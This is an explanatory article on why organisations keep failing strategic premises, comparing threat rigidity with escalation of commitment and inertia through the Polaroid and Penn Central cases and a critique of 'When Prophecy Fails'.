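# Threat rigidity: why organisations hold to a strategic premise as it fails

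## Strategic premises and the evidence against them

Threat rigidity is the tendency of an organisation in danger to take in less information, leave decisions to fewer and more senior people, and fall back on what it has practised most. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the idea in 1981. It is one of several competing explanations for why a company or agency may keep to its strategy for years after the facts behind it have changed. The explanations disagree about causes, and some predict opposite behaviour. Because "the strategy" can mean several different things, it helps to specify what the organisation is holding on to before comparing them.

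### Premises, and how evidence bears on them

A strategic premise is a belief about the world that must be true for a strategy to work. For a film manufacturer, "customers will keep buying film" is a premise. "Double film sales in ten years" is a goal, which the company can miss but which can't be false. "Build a second film factory" is a plan. "Electronic cameras will be in the shops within ten years" is a forecast. Forecasts are easy to confuse with premises because both can turn out wrong, but a strategy doesn't necessarily depend on a forecast. The manufacturer can change its mind about when electronic cameras will arrive and alter nothing else, as long as it expects the owners of those cameras to want prints on its film.

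Planners can find a premise by supposing a belief false and asking whether the plan still makes sense. The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning* credits this test to James Dewar and his colleagues, who counted an assumption as important if negating it would significantly change the plan. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, built a procedure on such "load-bearing" assumptions. Planners list what their existing plans assume and identify the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable to some plausible event. Then they choose signposts to watch, and actions that would shape the outcome or hedge against it.

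Writing the assumptions down is harder than it sounds. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), the research institute RAND's summary of the method, says that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Ordinary management reporting won't necessarily remind them. Managing Research Library's *strategic control* quotes a 1987 article by Schreyögg and Steinmann on the two questions companies traditionally ask: whether they are carrying out the strategy as planned, and whether it is producing the intended results. A company can answer yes to both for a long time while the premise is failing, particularly if the customers it will lose haven't left yet.

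Contrary evidence is an observation that is more likely if the premise is false than if it is true. Such evidence can count against a premise without refuting it, and this causes most of the difficulty. Suppose film sales fall by a tenth. The expectation that sales would hold depended not only on the premise but also on the price being right, the new camera working, shops stocking it and the economy avoiding recession. Any of these could have failed instead of the premise.

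Polaroid's instant photography business, for example, was losing ground well before digital cameras mattered. Easier-to-use 35 mm cameras arrived in the 1970s, and the number of local one-stop developing shops grew from 1,000 to 14,000 in the 1980s, according to *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a history of Polaroid's legal battle with Kodak. A Polaroid manager who saw weak instant-film sales in 1985 could therefore say, correctly, that people still wanted prints and still paid for film. Customers were going elsewhere, which was bad for Polaroid but hardly any evidence against the belief that photography makes its money from film.

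Some arithmetic shows how slowly a confident person ought to move. In odds form, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability) is:

odds on the premise after the observation = odds before × P(observation if the premise is true) ÷ P(observation if the premise is false)

Take a manager who is 90% sure of the premise, which is odds of 9 to 1. She sees a result that is twice as likely if the premise is false. Her odds halve to 4.5 to 1, and she should still be about 82% sure. A second such result, independent of the one before, takes her to 69%, a third to 53%, and only the fourth takes her below even odds, to 36%. She can be quite right, then, not to abandon the strategy at any of the early steps. What she can't do is explain each result away and go back to 90% every time, because then no number of results will ever move her. (Independence matters as well. Four reports about the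 same bad quarter are closer to one observation than to four.)

A company can receive evidence against its strategic premise even in a year of record profits, for example from a consultant's report or a competitor's prototype.

Premise revision means changing or giving up the belief on which a strategy rests. A change in prices, products or even technology is only a change of tactics if the strategy still depends on the old belief being true.

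### Repeating, investing more, and believing

People who call an organisation "rigid" may mean that it is doing the same as before, that it is putting more money and people into what it was doing, or that its leaders still believe the premise. Researchers call the second escalation of commitment when it follows a bad result. The three often occur together, but not always.

A firm can continue a strategy without believing the premise behind it. The owners of a declining newspaper may know that print is finished and keep printing because the remaining subscribers pay and a new business would cost more than it earned. More investment doesn't prove belief either, since a manager may put money into a failing project to avoid admitting to others a mistake she has already recognised. Conversely, an organisation can replace its technology and staff and redirect much of its research budget while its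 managers still use the old belief to decide which new projects get to market.

Evidence that an organisation kept acting the same way doesn't establish that its leaders still believed the premise. Outsiders can count repeated actions and added spending, but they have to infer belief from what leaders said and, better, from which proposals they rejected and why.

### Polaroid and digital photography

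Edwin Land founded Polaroid in 1937, and the company introduced the first instant camera in 1948. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) is the best-known study of what happened to Polaroid when photography went digital. Earlier work had mostly explained the troubles of established firms by the fact that firms learn locally, getting better at things close to what they already do. Tripsas and Gavetti argued that managers' understanding of the world also steers where a company searches, and therefore which capabilities it develops.

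Polaroid's premise was that profit comes from film, not cameras. Managers called it the razor/blade model, after the practice of selling razors cheaply and making money on the blades. *Polaroid* (Davies, 2009), a set of MIT lecture slides that draws on the study, quotes one manager as saying "all the money is in the software", by which he meant film. The premise was accurate. As late as 1993, *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the company had low or no margins on cameras and good profits on film.

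Polaroid's own pricing was part of the reason it could not make money on hardware. According to *Poloroid Redux* (2009), routes2market's blog account of the case, the company at first earned money on both cameras and film. Only later did it cut camera prices to get more cameras into use and raise the price of film. The policy worked very well, and over time Polaroid came to believe that it could not make money on hardware. This belief depended on a second one, that customers value a physical print. If they did not, they would have no reason to buy film.

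Polaroid failed despite its knowledge of digital technology. *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall*, an extract from Buse's history of the company, describes a 1980 patent application for an electronic camera with a screen on the back, on which the user could look at a picture and then print, reject or store it. Polaroid set up a research unit for electronic imaging in 1981. Digital imaging took more than 40% of the research budget by 1989, on Davies' figures, and 66% by 1996. The engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution camera in 1991, and routes2market judges that it performed far better for its price than most products then on the market.

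The evidence that reached senior managers was also fairly specific. In 1984 Polaroid commissioned a 63-page report on electronic photography. As Buse quotes it, the report expected amateur photography to move towards electronic processing, display on a television and storage on disk, with "optional hard copy output". By predicting that people would view pictures on a screen and print them only if they wanted to, the report challenged the belief underlying the film premise. A forecast only that cameras would become electronic would not have done so. By July 1991 the general prediction was in the business press, where Fortune's *The New Look of Photography* (1991) forecast that change sometime in the 1990s would eliminate film, chemicals and darkrooms.

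An outsider hired for Polaroid's digital group, quoted by routes2market, remembered five years of constant fighting with senior executives over whether the film business had a future. The executives asked where the film was in the proposed camera. They objected mainly to the margins, asking, "Why 38 percent? I can get 70 percent on film."

Taken as a comparison between two existing businesses, that objection is sound. As a reply to the evidence it assumes the point in dispute. If the 1984 report was right, the 70% was going to apply to fewer and fewer packs of film, and the proper comparison was between 38% on a camera and whatever film would earn once most customers had stopped needing it. The executives used the premise to judge a proposal whose whole rationale was that the premise might fail. (The quotation does come from someone who lost the argument, and the executives might have told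 it differently.)

Polaroid kept paying for digital research but let very little of it become a consumer product. The large exception was Helios, a digital system for printing medical scans. It used a laser to write the image, but Diagnostic Imaging's *Polaroid moves Helios market* describes its output as 8 × 10-inch transparencies on a special film. A hospital that bought the machine would keep buying film for it, which was the razor/blade model again. Helios got up to four times as much money as the digital camera, according to Enterprise Garage's *Case Study*, a blog summary of the study by Tripsas and Gavetti. According to the same summary, Polaroid hired about 300 digital-imaging engineers in the 1990s and lost nearly all of them within five years.

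Polaroid sold its microelectronics laboratory to MIT in 1993. Its first digital camera, the PDC-2000, did not come out until 1996, when more than forty firms were already selling digital cameras. Davies puts its price at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 established products still brought in over 90% of revenue, and digital imaging had lost between $120 million and $130 million.

The delay had other causes besides the premise. Buse calls the profit margin on film the most obvious explanation, but adds that the laboratories were never satisfied with the resolution of their own prototypes. Polaroid was sensitive about image quality because many photographers thought its film inferior. Enterprise Garage mentions employees who had spent their whole careers improving film and did not want to abandon that work. Polaroid was also slow. It was used to projects that took many years and ended in a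 camera nobody else could make, and it had little experience of manufacturing electronics cheaply. If Polaroid had dropped the premise in 1991, it would still have had to compete with Sony and might well have lost.

Polaroid's plans around 2001 are better evidence that the belief itself persisted, because the technology had changed by then but the company still expected to make its money from consumables. It announced two digital printing technologies, Opal and Onyx. In WhatTheyThink's *Polaroid Announces Revolutionary Digital Printing Technologies*, the executive in charge, Sandra Lawrence, promised "consumable products" with margins of 40 to 60% or more. Polaroid would now sell digital printing supplies instead of film, but the razor/blade model was intact, so by the definition above this was a change of tactics.

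The chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, supported the plan with a survey. Only 2% of the images that people had printed in the previous year were digital, he said in InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*, although people had bought more than 11 million digital cameras. Polaroid took this to mean that printing digital pictures was still too complicated and expensive, and that a better printer would meet a large hidden demand. But the figure would also be low if people with digital cameras didn't much want prints, or if most cameras in use still took film. The survey alone couldn't show which explanation was right, and Polaroid chose the one under which its business survived.

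The managers' belief that cameras earn little was still about right. InternetNews described fierce competition and low margins in digital cameras, even though Polaroid by then ranked second to Sony in overall sales. (That ranking also counts against routes2market's claim that the company left the digital market within five years.) The managers' belief that customers would keep paying for prints was failing, but the market moved late. According to Polaroid's *Digital v. Film*, a page of figures from a camera manual that doesn't make their origin clear, film cameras outsold digital ones worldwide by 66 million to 18.5 million in 2001 and fell behind only in 2004. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2001, so managers who waited for sales figures to settle the question would have waited until after the company had failed.

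There are four main explanations for why a premise like this one survives. The first is threat. Danger narrows what an organisation's leaders pay attention to and who gets to decide, so they fall back on what they know. The second is commitment and inertia. People have already put money and reputation into the course, and routines, customers and investors hold the organisation to it. The third, the search explanation, is that managers are under too little pressure. They look for alternatives only when results fall below what they consider satisfactory, and a 70% margin can keep results above that level for years. The fourth is that persistence is often reasonable, because the evidence is noisy, switching is expensive, and many premises that look doomed turn out to be true.

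## The threat-rigidity account: danger narrows attention and control

People in danger tend to notice less and to do what they have practised most. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat rigidity effects in organizational behavior*, argued that groups and organisations respond similarly. If they are right, an organisation may get worse at questioning its strategic premise just as the premise starts to fail.

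Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*, give the theory's definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive coming harm to their vital interests. They usually see the situation as negative, likely to bring loss and largely outside their control. Because the definition depends on perception, managers who haven't noticed that their market is disappearing aren't under threat in this sense, however much danger the company is in. The theory therefore covers what happens once people believe they are in trouble, but can't explain why an organisation misses the danger to begin with.

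Under threat, people use fewer sources, consider fewer alternatives and pass on simpler messages (restriction of information). Decisions also move to fewer people, higher up, and formal rules multiply (constriction of control). According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the paper, these changes together push people towards the well-learned response, the action they have practised most and that worked before.

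Someone who takes in few facts about the present situation fills the gaps from memory, so it looks like one she has already met. If a few senior people make the decisions, fewer others get the chance to say that the situation looks different to them. The senior people probably also earned their promotions while the old response was working.

### Individuals, groups and organisations

Staw and his colleagues drew on stress experiments to explain how individuals respond to threat. *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), a set of unsigned study notes on the paper, lists the main effects. People under threat attend to dominant cues and overlook peripheral ones. They rely heavily on their existing expectations and have trouble processing new information. They may also fail to heed warnings or follow directions.

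A finance director whose company is short of cash may check the bank balance every morning and stop reading the reports on why customers are leaving. With only the balance to go on, she sees a shortage like the last one, so she cuts spending again. Evidence against a premise is particularly easy to miss in this way because much of it is peripheral to begin with. It comes from a competitor's prototype or a few unusual customers, and dealing with it is less urgent than dealing with the bank.

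When members of a group blame a threat on something outside the group and expect to overcome it, they strengthen their ties with each other and weaken their ties with other groups. They also support the existing leaders and seek consensus. Much of the harm comes from seeking consensus, because members ignore alternatives to the favoured solution and play down dissenting views to reach agreement, while the dominant members gain influence. Psych Safety points out that these changes come with things that feel like virtues at the time. For example, a member who keeps quiet about her doubts can see herself as loyal, and her colleagues would probably see her that way too.

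This resembles groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for what goes wrong when a close-knit group values agreement too highly. The faults listed in *group effectiveness* include searching poorly for information, not examining the risks of the preferred solution and not reconsidering options rejected early on. Janis blamed cohesion, but Staw and his colleagues noticed that every case he had used to build the theory also involved an external threat. Perhaps the threat starts the process, and cohesion is only one of its results. They also cited an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not worsen their decisions, although Janis's theory predicted that it would.

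The experiment is the stronger part of that argument, although it is better evidence against cohesion as a cause of groupthink than for threat. The observation about Janis's cases is weaker because he studied policy fiascoes, and governments making large policy decisions often face some outside danger, even when they decide well. To show that threat was responsible, one would also need to know how often groups under threat avoided groupthink, which can't be learned from a collection of fiascoes.

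For an organisation, the threat may be a shortage of resources, a competitor or a shrinking market. The theory explains an organisation's response more by overload than by anxiety. The management writer McGrath describes a chief executive in a crisis hearing from frightened employees, shareholders who want a plan, a leadership team under similar pressure and reporters with awkward questions. Managers receive more messages than they can absorb, so they listen to fewer and simpler ones and otherwise rely on what they already know. They also centralise authority, add formal procedures and look for savings.

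The savings matter because an organisation can become more efficient at the wrong thing. One of the paper's examples, which McGrath quotes, is Chrysler during the oil crisis. As petrol prices rose, the company kept up large, efficient production runs of its biggest cars, which used the most petrol, until it had far more of them than it could sell. Someone inside the factories could have reported real improvements until the unsold cars piled up.

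It is doubtful that all this is one effect at three levels. Fear narrows what a person notices, but a company's communication channels can be overloaded while its chief executive is calm, and a chief executive can be terrified when few messages are coming in. The outcomes are similar, and the theory describes them in the same words, but their causes may differ. A company may also turn rigid only because the few people who run it are under stress, with no separate effect at the level of the organisation.

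### When danger divides a group

If a group's members instead blame the threat on their own failings, or don't expect to win, the theory predicts roughly the opposite behaviour. Cohesion falls, the leaders' position weakens, people begin to disagree openly and control loosens. Psych Safety calls this the part of the model that people usually forget.

Early in a decline, managers can plausibly blame a recession or an unfair competitor and assume that the company will survive, so they are likely to close ranks and hold to the failing premise. After several bad years, some of them will no longer blame outside causes or expect the company to survive, and open disagreement about the premise becomes more likely. By then the company may have little money left to change its strategy.

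Leaders can influence which of these happens. A chief executive who persuades the board that outsiders caused the trouble protects his own position and, intentionally or not, makes the strategy harder to question.

The condition also makes the theory harder to test. An observer can explain a united board by saying that its members must have blamed an outside threat, and a quarrelling board by saying that they must have blamed themselves. Unless a researcher finds out what the members believed beforehand, the theory will fit either result. The condition is still reasonable, since people do treat a lost war differently from one they think they are winning, but it needs its own evidence.

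Rigidity isn't always a mistake. Staw and his colleagues distinguished incremental change, in which earlier experience still applies, from radical change, in which it doesn't. A railroad that cuts spending in an ordinary recession, as it did in the last one, may be doing the right thing, and a leader who insisted on something new would waste money the company needs. But if the railroad is permanently losing freight to lorries, cutting spending only makes it worse at competing with them. Staw and his colleagues called the effect two-edged because it raises an organisation's chance of either survival or extinction, depending on the kind of change.

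Managers often can't tell whether a change is incremental. The first year of a permanent decline can look just like the first year of a recession. A manager who falls back on the familiar response may have considered the distinction and wrongly guessed that the change was incremental.

Later writers have tended to drop the 1981 theory's argument that rigidity might be functional. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that "threat rigidity" has become a pejorative term. McGrath advises leaders facing threatening change to "double-down on flexibility", which is good advice only if the change has made their experience useless. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency planners, stays closer to the original theory. It accepts that learned responses can be effective, and warns against them mainly when a threat is large, new and unforeseen.

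### What the theory rested on

The 1981 paper reported no new data. Its argument drew on earlier stress experiments on individuals, studies of cohesion and conformity in groups, and studies of crisis and retrenchment in organisations. Much of the evidence about individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

A review of this kind can show that similar findings recur, but not that they have a common cause. The authors acknowledged that the literatures they combined used overlapping rather than equivalent ideas of threat and control, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. For example, "threat" may refer to a frightening laboratory experiment that ends after an hour, or to a firm's loss of its market, which managers have months to think about. Psych Safety recommends treating the parallel between the levels as a well-argued proposition rather than a demonstrated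 fact, and that seems right. Researchers have since tested parts of the theory, though DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still ask for work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

The company examples are also weak evidence because all three companies were in serious trouble. Besides Chrysler, the paper cites Penn Central, a railroad that went bankrupt, and the Saturday Evening Post, a magazine that kept raising its prices as its circulation dropped. The theory predicts that some companies will do the familiar thing in a crisis and recover, but those companies don't make memorable examples of rigidity.

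### Repeating a response and investing more

The theory predicts a return to the well-learned response, which isn't the same as escalation of commitment. Sometimes the familiar response is to spend more, as when a company has always answered a fall in sales with more advertising. But many organisations habitually respond to trouble by spending less, and the cost-cutting that Staw and his colleagues predicted is hardly an escalation.

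In the 1960s Penn Central tried to get into air cargo by investing in Executive Jet Aviation, despite rulings by the regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, that barred railroads from owning air cargo businesses. When the board discovered the arrangement and ordered Penn Central to sell, the company kept investing. It had lost over $31 million in cash by the end of 1969. The habit of doing what had worked before can't explain this, because a railroad has no well-learned response in the air cargo business. The dividends Penn Central paid during the same period fit the threat-rigidity theory better. Railroad shareholders had received dividends for many years, and paying them put no money into the business.

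### Penn Central's dividends

The Pennsylvania and New York Central railroads merged to form Penn Central on 1 February 1968, and the company went bankrupt on 21 June 1970. In the passage McGrath quotes, Staw and his colleagues cite it as a case of rigidity because it "continued paying dividends until cash flow dried up completely."

The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and bonds, investigated the collapse and questioned nearly 200 witnesses. According to the SEC's *The Financial Collapse of the Penn Central Company* (1972), the railroad paid $0.60 a share each quarter until the board omitted the payment for the last quarter of 1969. The contrast with the company's results is severe:

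| | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profit of the whole group | $87.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Loss from running the railroad | $142.4 million | $193.2 million |
| Dividends paid | $55.4 million | $43.4 million |

Accounting raised the reported profits in the top row considerably. Penn Central sold property and collected special dividends from its subsidiaries to show earnings, but many of these deals brought in little or no cash. It could legally pay the dividend because it had more than $500 million of retained profits from earlier years on paper, but it had to borrow the money at high interest rates.

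These figures don't quite fit the paper's sentence. Penn Central spent more cash than it took in during every one of the 29 months from the merger to the bankruptcy, and incoming cash had stopped covering the dividend some time before the merger. So the company went on paying dividends long after the cash flow had dried up, but the board did stop them in late November 1969, almost seven months before the bankruptcy. The dividends came to nearly $100 million, about a fifth of the roughly half a billion dollars that drained away between the merger and the bankruptcy. Stopping them at the merger would have delayed the bankruptcy but not prevented it.

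Much of what the managers did looks like threat rigidity. On 10 September 1969 David Bevan, the chief financial officer, wrote to the chairman, Stuart Saunders, that Penn Central must "preserve every dollar possible" and should stop its capital projects until someone had checked each one. Saunders passed the request on and told the purchasing side to buy nothing that wasn't absolutely necessary. In the same quarter the company paid its shareholders a dividend of more than $14 million. The managers were looking for savings in railway yards and stocks of spare parts, but they paid the dividend as usual, although it was the largest payment they could simply have declined to make. They may have been so used to the dividend that they no longer saw it as spending.

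But the SEC staff concluded that Penn Central kept paying the dividend mainly to project an image of "optimism and soundness". It needed that image because it depended on short-term loans. By October 1969 it had permission to have $200 million of commercial paper outstanding. This is unsecured debt that a company sells to investors and must repay or replace within months. Penn Central continually sold new paper to repay the old. If the buyers had lost confidence, it would have had to find the whole sum in cash, and its banks were close to their lending limits. Those buyers would have taken an omitted dividend as a sign that something was wrong.

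On this explanation, the managers kept paying the dividend because they understood their position fairly well. Bevan had warned Saunders about an "extremely low cash position" in September 1967, before the merger, and by early 1969 management realised that the company was approaching the limit of what it could borrow. On 25 June 1969 the directors discussed omitting the dividend, but declared it anyway and arranged a special meeting in August to review it. Under threat rigidity, they should not have considered omitting it, or should at least have found that option hard to see.

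A wish to look financially sound also explains the dividend better than habit does. The Pennsylvania Railroad raised it from $1.25 a share in 1964 to $2.40 by 1967, although only a few years earlier its chairman had told regulators that the merger was necessary to avert a possible bankruptcy. A company falling back on familiar practice under threat would probably have left the rate unchanged. Penn Central's managers also found new ways to borrow. They began selling commercial paper, then almost unknown among railroads, and set up a subsidiary in Curaçao to borrow dollars and Swiss francs in Europe. "Rigid" is an odd description of these managers, although they borrowed in new ways to avoid changing anything else.

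Penn Central's directors are a harder case. They may really have known too little, since they claimed not to have known how bad the finances were until near the end. They received no written budgets or cash-flow figures and relied on what managers told them in meetings. The theory predicts that people will use less information once they feel threatened, but the directors had worked in the same way before the merger. They began asking for more information in late 1969, when the danger was plain, though what they got wasn't much use to them.

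The prediction about formal rules also fails. According to *Public Offerings*, a chapter of the same report, bankers preparing to sell a Penn Central subsidiary's bonds in March 1970 asked for the railroad's budget for the year, but it didn't have one. The company told them that the railroad's size and lack of financial controls made forecasting impossible. Bevan then gave them his own forecast, in which the railroad would break even by the third quarter.

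The board's behaviour does match the theory's forgotten condition. Management blamed the unions, the government, interest rates, the recession and the passenger trains that regulators required it to run. In August 1969, after a lawsuit accused Bevan of misconduct, the directors approved an investigation, then cancelled it when he threatened to resign. By November one director, Robert Odell, had concluded that the managers themselves were the problem. He invited the outside directors to dinner to discuss this, and the next day he moved to dismiss both Bevan and Saunders. He failed and resigned in February. The board dismissed the two men, along with Alfred Perlman, the former head of the New York Central, on 8 June 1970, less than two weeks before the bankruptcy.

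So the directors stood by management while they accepted its explanation, and the open dissent came from someone who blamed management. Staw and his colleagues would predict this, but so would almost anyone. The directors also had an ordinary reason to keep Bevan in August, since he was the company's only important contact with its lenders.

The need to reassure lenders explains the dividend better than threat rigidity does. It also explains the borrowing, the accounting, the optimistic public statements, and why the directors considered stopping the dividend but didn't. The managers could still have been frightened, and fear might well have made them focus too much on next month's loans and too little on whether the merged railroad could ever make money, which is the kind of narrowed attention the theory describes. But a company that keeps up a familiar practice to deceive its creditors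 may know that its strategy is failing.

According to the threat-rigidity account, Polaroid's executives asked where the film was in a digital camera because the danger to their film business had narrowed their attention to what they knew best.

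## The commitment and inertia account: past investment and routine hold the organisation in place

People can hold to a failing strategy without being afraid. They may have chosen it themselves and not want to admit a mistake, which leads to escalation of commitment. Structural inertia can also keep a strategy going without anyone having to defend it, because the organisation's customers, budgets and habits all suit the old business. Neither explanation depends on the narrowed attention and centralised control of threat rigidity. Barry Staw published the founding experiment on escalation five years before he and his colleagues proposed threat rigidity.

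### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive making investment decisions. One group gave research and development money to one of a company's two divisions. Staw then moved the scenario forward some years, told each student whether that division had done well or badly, and asked how much more to give it. He told a second group that another financial officer had made the first decision, and asked them to make only the second.

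Each student had either chosen the division or inherited it, and it had either succeeded or failed, giving four conditions. Students committed the most money when they had chosen the division themselves and it had failed.

Giving more to a failing division can be rational. It may need research money more than a successful one, and the students couldn't know whether the money would rescue it. But the students who had inherited a failing division could reason in the same way, and they gave it less. So the extra money had something to do with having made the first choice. Staw's explanation was self-justification. If the division recovers, the original decision turns out to have been right, and the student never has to admit a mistake.

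Another explanation is that students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while some of those who inherited it would have picked the other. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out more confident should still be more confident after the same bad news. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009 that such preferences explain much of the apparent effect of responsibility. If they are right, moving a failing project to a new manager will help only when that manager doesn't already favour it.

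In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) tried to combine the known causes of escalation in one model. After a setback, people can often hope to recover the loss by committing more, but if that also fails, they have a bigger loss to recover. In the model, people commit more partly to justify the earlier decision to themselves and to others. They also consider how likely the project is to succeed and how much success would be worth. Finally, they follow a norm of consistency, because people tend to admire leaders who stick to a course and think less of those who keep changing it.

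Later work supports the idea that persistence has a social reward. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments (with plans published before data collection) with 3,888 participants. They found that people trust decision makers who escalate, and that those decision makers do prove more trustworthy. A manager who abandons a project may therefore lose her colleagues' trust even if everyone agrees that the project was bad, because she has shown them that she might abandon them too.

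### Which causes of escalation held up

A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that people escalated their commitment more when they were personally responsible for the first decision, as Staw had found, and when they faced a threat to their ego. They also persisted more when they had already spent a lot of money or time and when the project was close to completion. They persisted less when they had information about other uses for the money, or when they expected to regret carrying on.

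These findings fit the backward-looking part of Staw's model, except that public evaluation of the decision made little difference, which counts against the idea that people escalate mainly to save face. The most important social cause was group cohesion, and the most important organisational cause was conflict of interest between managers and the company, as when a manager would lose their job if a project were cancelled. Few researchers had studied the organisational causes, although these matter most for a strategy involving thousands of people.

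The forward-looking part of the model also predicted behaviour well. People invested more when recent results were improving and less when the decision was riskier, as sensible investors do. "Escalation" in this literature is therefore a mixture of bias and ordinary judgement.

Money already spent on a project shouldn't affect the decision to continue it. If finishing a product will cost $3 million and the product will bring in $2 million, the company loses $1 million by finishing it, whether it has spent $1 million so far or $50 million. The money already spent is a sunk cost, and continuing because of it is the sunk-cost fallacy.

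In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had subjects work to earn a lottery, then offered to exchange it for one that was better in every respect. Keeping the original couldn't be sensible, yet 23% kept it. About a third of the effect came from a general tendency to overvalue whatever one owns, so the effort already spent still explains a good part of it. The other 77% switched, which suggests that most people can let go of a past investment when the better option is this obvious, but an organisation with a failing strategy rarely has an alternative that is better in every respect.

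People may hold to a past investment partly because they want to avoid waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies by the psychologist Hal Arkes and reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. People can have this motive without having made a mistake they want to hide.

Staw's own result has replicated less well. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated his experiment with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's replication database entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists this failure and one mixed result, a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether handing responsibility to someone else reduces escalation. In 2025 *A Replication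 and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* reported partial support for Staw.

So the evidence for the effect of personal responsibility is weaker than its fame suggests. The meta-analysis came before all three replications, and an average of published studies will be too high if researchers tended not to publish null results. The sunk-cost effect has better support. But the experiments on both effects mostly record what one person does with a sum of money, often imaginary, over an hour or so, whereas a board can also call in auditors, argue for months or dismiss the manager who made the first decision.

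The experiments also measure allocations rather than beliefs. A stronger claim would help explain why a premise survives, namely that people who are committed enough come to believe it more firmly when the evidence goes against them.

### When Prophecy Fails

The best-known case for this claim comes from a small religious group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages saying that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and published *When Prophecy Fails* about the group in 1956.

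According to the book, the group had shown little interest in converts before the flood date. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. The members then telephoned the newspapers they had been avoiding, and tried harder than before to spread their beliefs. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains this by the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs. The members couldn't deny that the flood hadn't come, and they had given up too much to drop their belief. But persuading other people would at least make it seem less foolish.

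The book predicts this only under certain conditions. Believers must hold the belief with deep conviction and have taken actions for it that are hard to undo. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers must recognise that events have done so. They must also have other believers around them. An executive team can meet most of these conditions, which is part of the book's appeal to people who study organisations. But strategic premises are usually too vague for events to refute clearly. For example, there is no single date on which the premise that customers will keep buying film can be tested.

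Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, challenged nearly all of this using Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of the researchers' notes. He argued that the group had been recruiting all along. Charles Laughead, a doctor, and his wife Lillian were Martin's most important followers. In August 1954 he sent an announcement of the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, none of them printed it, but the magazine Roundhouse did in September, and printed a sequel in October. The notes also describe members pressing a group of teenage boys to accept that they were among the chosen.

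The book treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a door-to-door salesman of cemetery plots, and the book included this in its account of a group that hardly recruited. On 18 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive as predicted, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for more than an hour and a half, and the book presented this as an example of the group's new energy in winning converts.

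The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and regarded him as spiritually important. When the saucers failed to come, he pressed the members to admit it, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said that he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead, who had lost his university job over the prophecy, replied at length, saying, "I've turned my back on the world. I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that explained why there was no flood.

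Laughead's speech is still good evidence that people sometimes conclude that they must believe something because of what they have given up. But he was comforting a man he took for a spiritual leader, and might have spoken differently to his wife. The book presents the message as the group's own way of rescuing its belief, but it came after a researcher had rejected Martin's first attempt and encouraged her to try again.

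The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. She taught under another name for decades, and in none of the 24 volumes of her teachings that Kelly lists does she defend the flood prophecy or the message that explained away its failure. Kelly found no sign that the Laugheads formally recanted, but they kept writing and talking about aliens without promoting the prophecy.

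Festinger's own accounts are also inconsistent. According to the book, only eight of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, were heavily committed, and several members drifted away. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

Kelly concludes that the authors knew their central claims were false. The evidence that they interfered and left things out is strong. His case that nothing changed after the flood date is less complete, because the group turned away most reporters before that date and telephoned them afterwards. Kelly suggests that the members had been busy preparing to leave and later wanted to answer the mockery. This is a plausible explanation of why their behaviour changed, but the book's explanation fits that particular change as well.

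The forecast of a flood on 21 December rested on a belief that was more like a premise, that extraterrestrials were speaking to Dorothy Martin. The forecast was abandoned within weeks, but Martin kept the premise for the rest of her life and found new followers who shared it. Kelly doesn't count this as belief surviving refutation, because the claim in *When Prophecy Fails* was about the prophecy, and that is fair as a criticism of the book. For an organisation, the survival of the premise is more interesting. Still, surviving a failed forecast doesn't mean that the premise became stronger because of it.

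Other groups provide little support for the idea that failure increases conviction. Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied Pentecostals after a predicted apocalypse did not happen and found no lasting conviction and no increase in recruiting. Balch and colleagues (1983) found that a failed prediction reduced the size, conviction and enthusiasm of a Baha'i group. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. Some scholars of religion still argue that groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly points out that surviving groups are much easier to find and study than ones that have dissolved.

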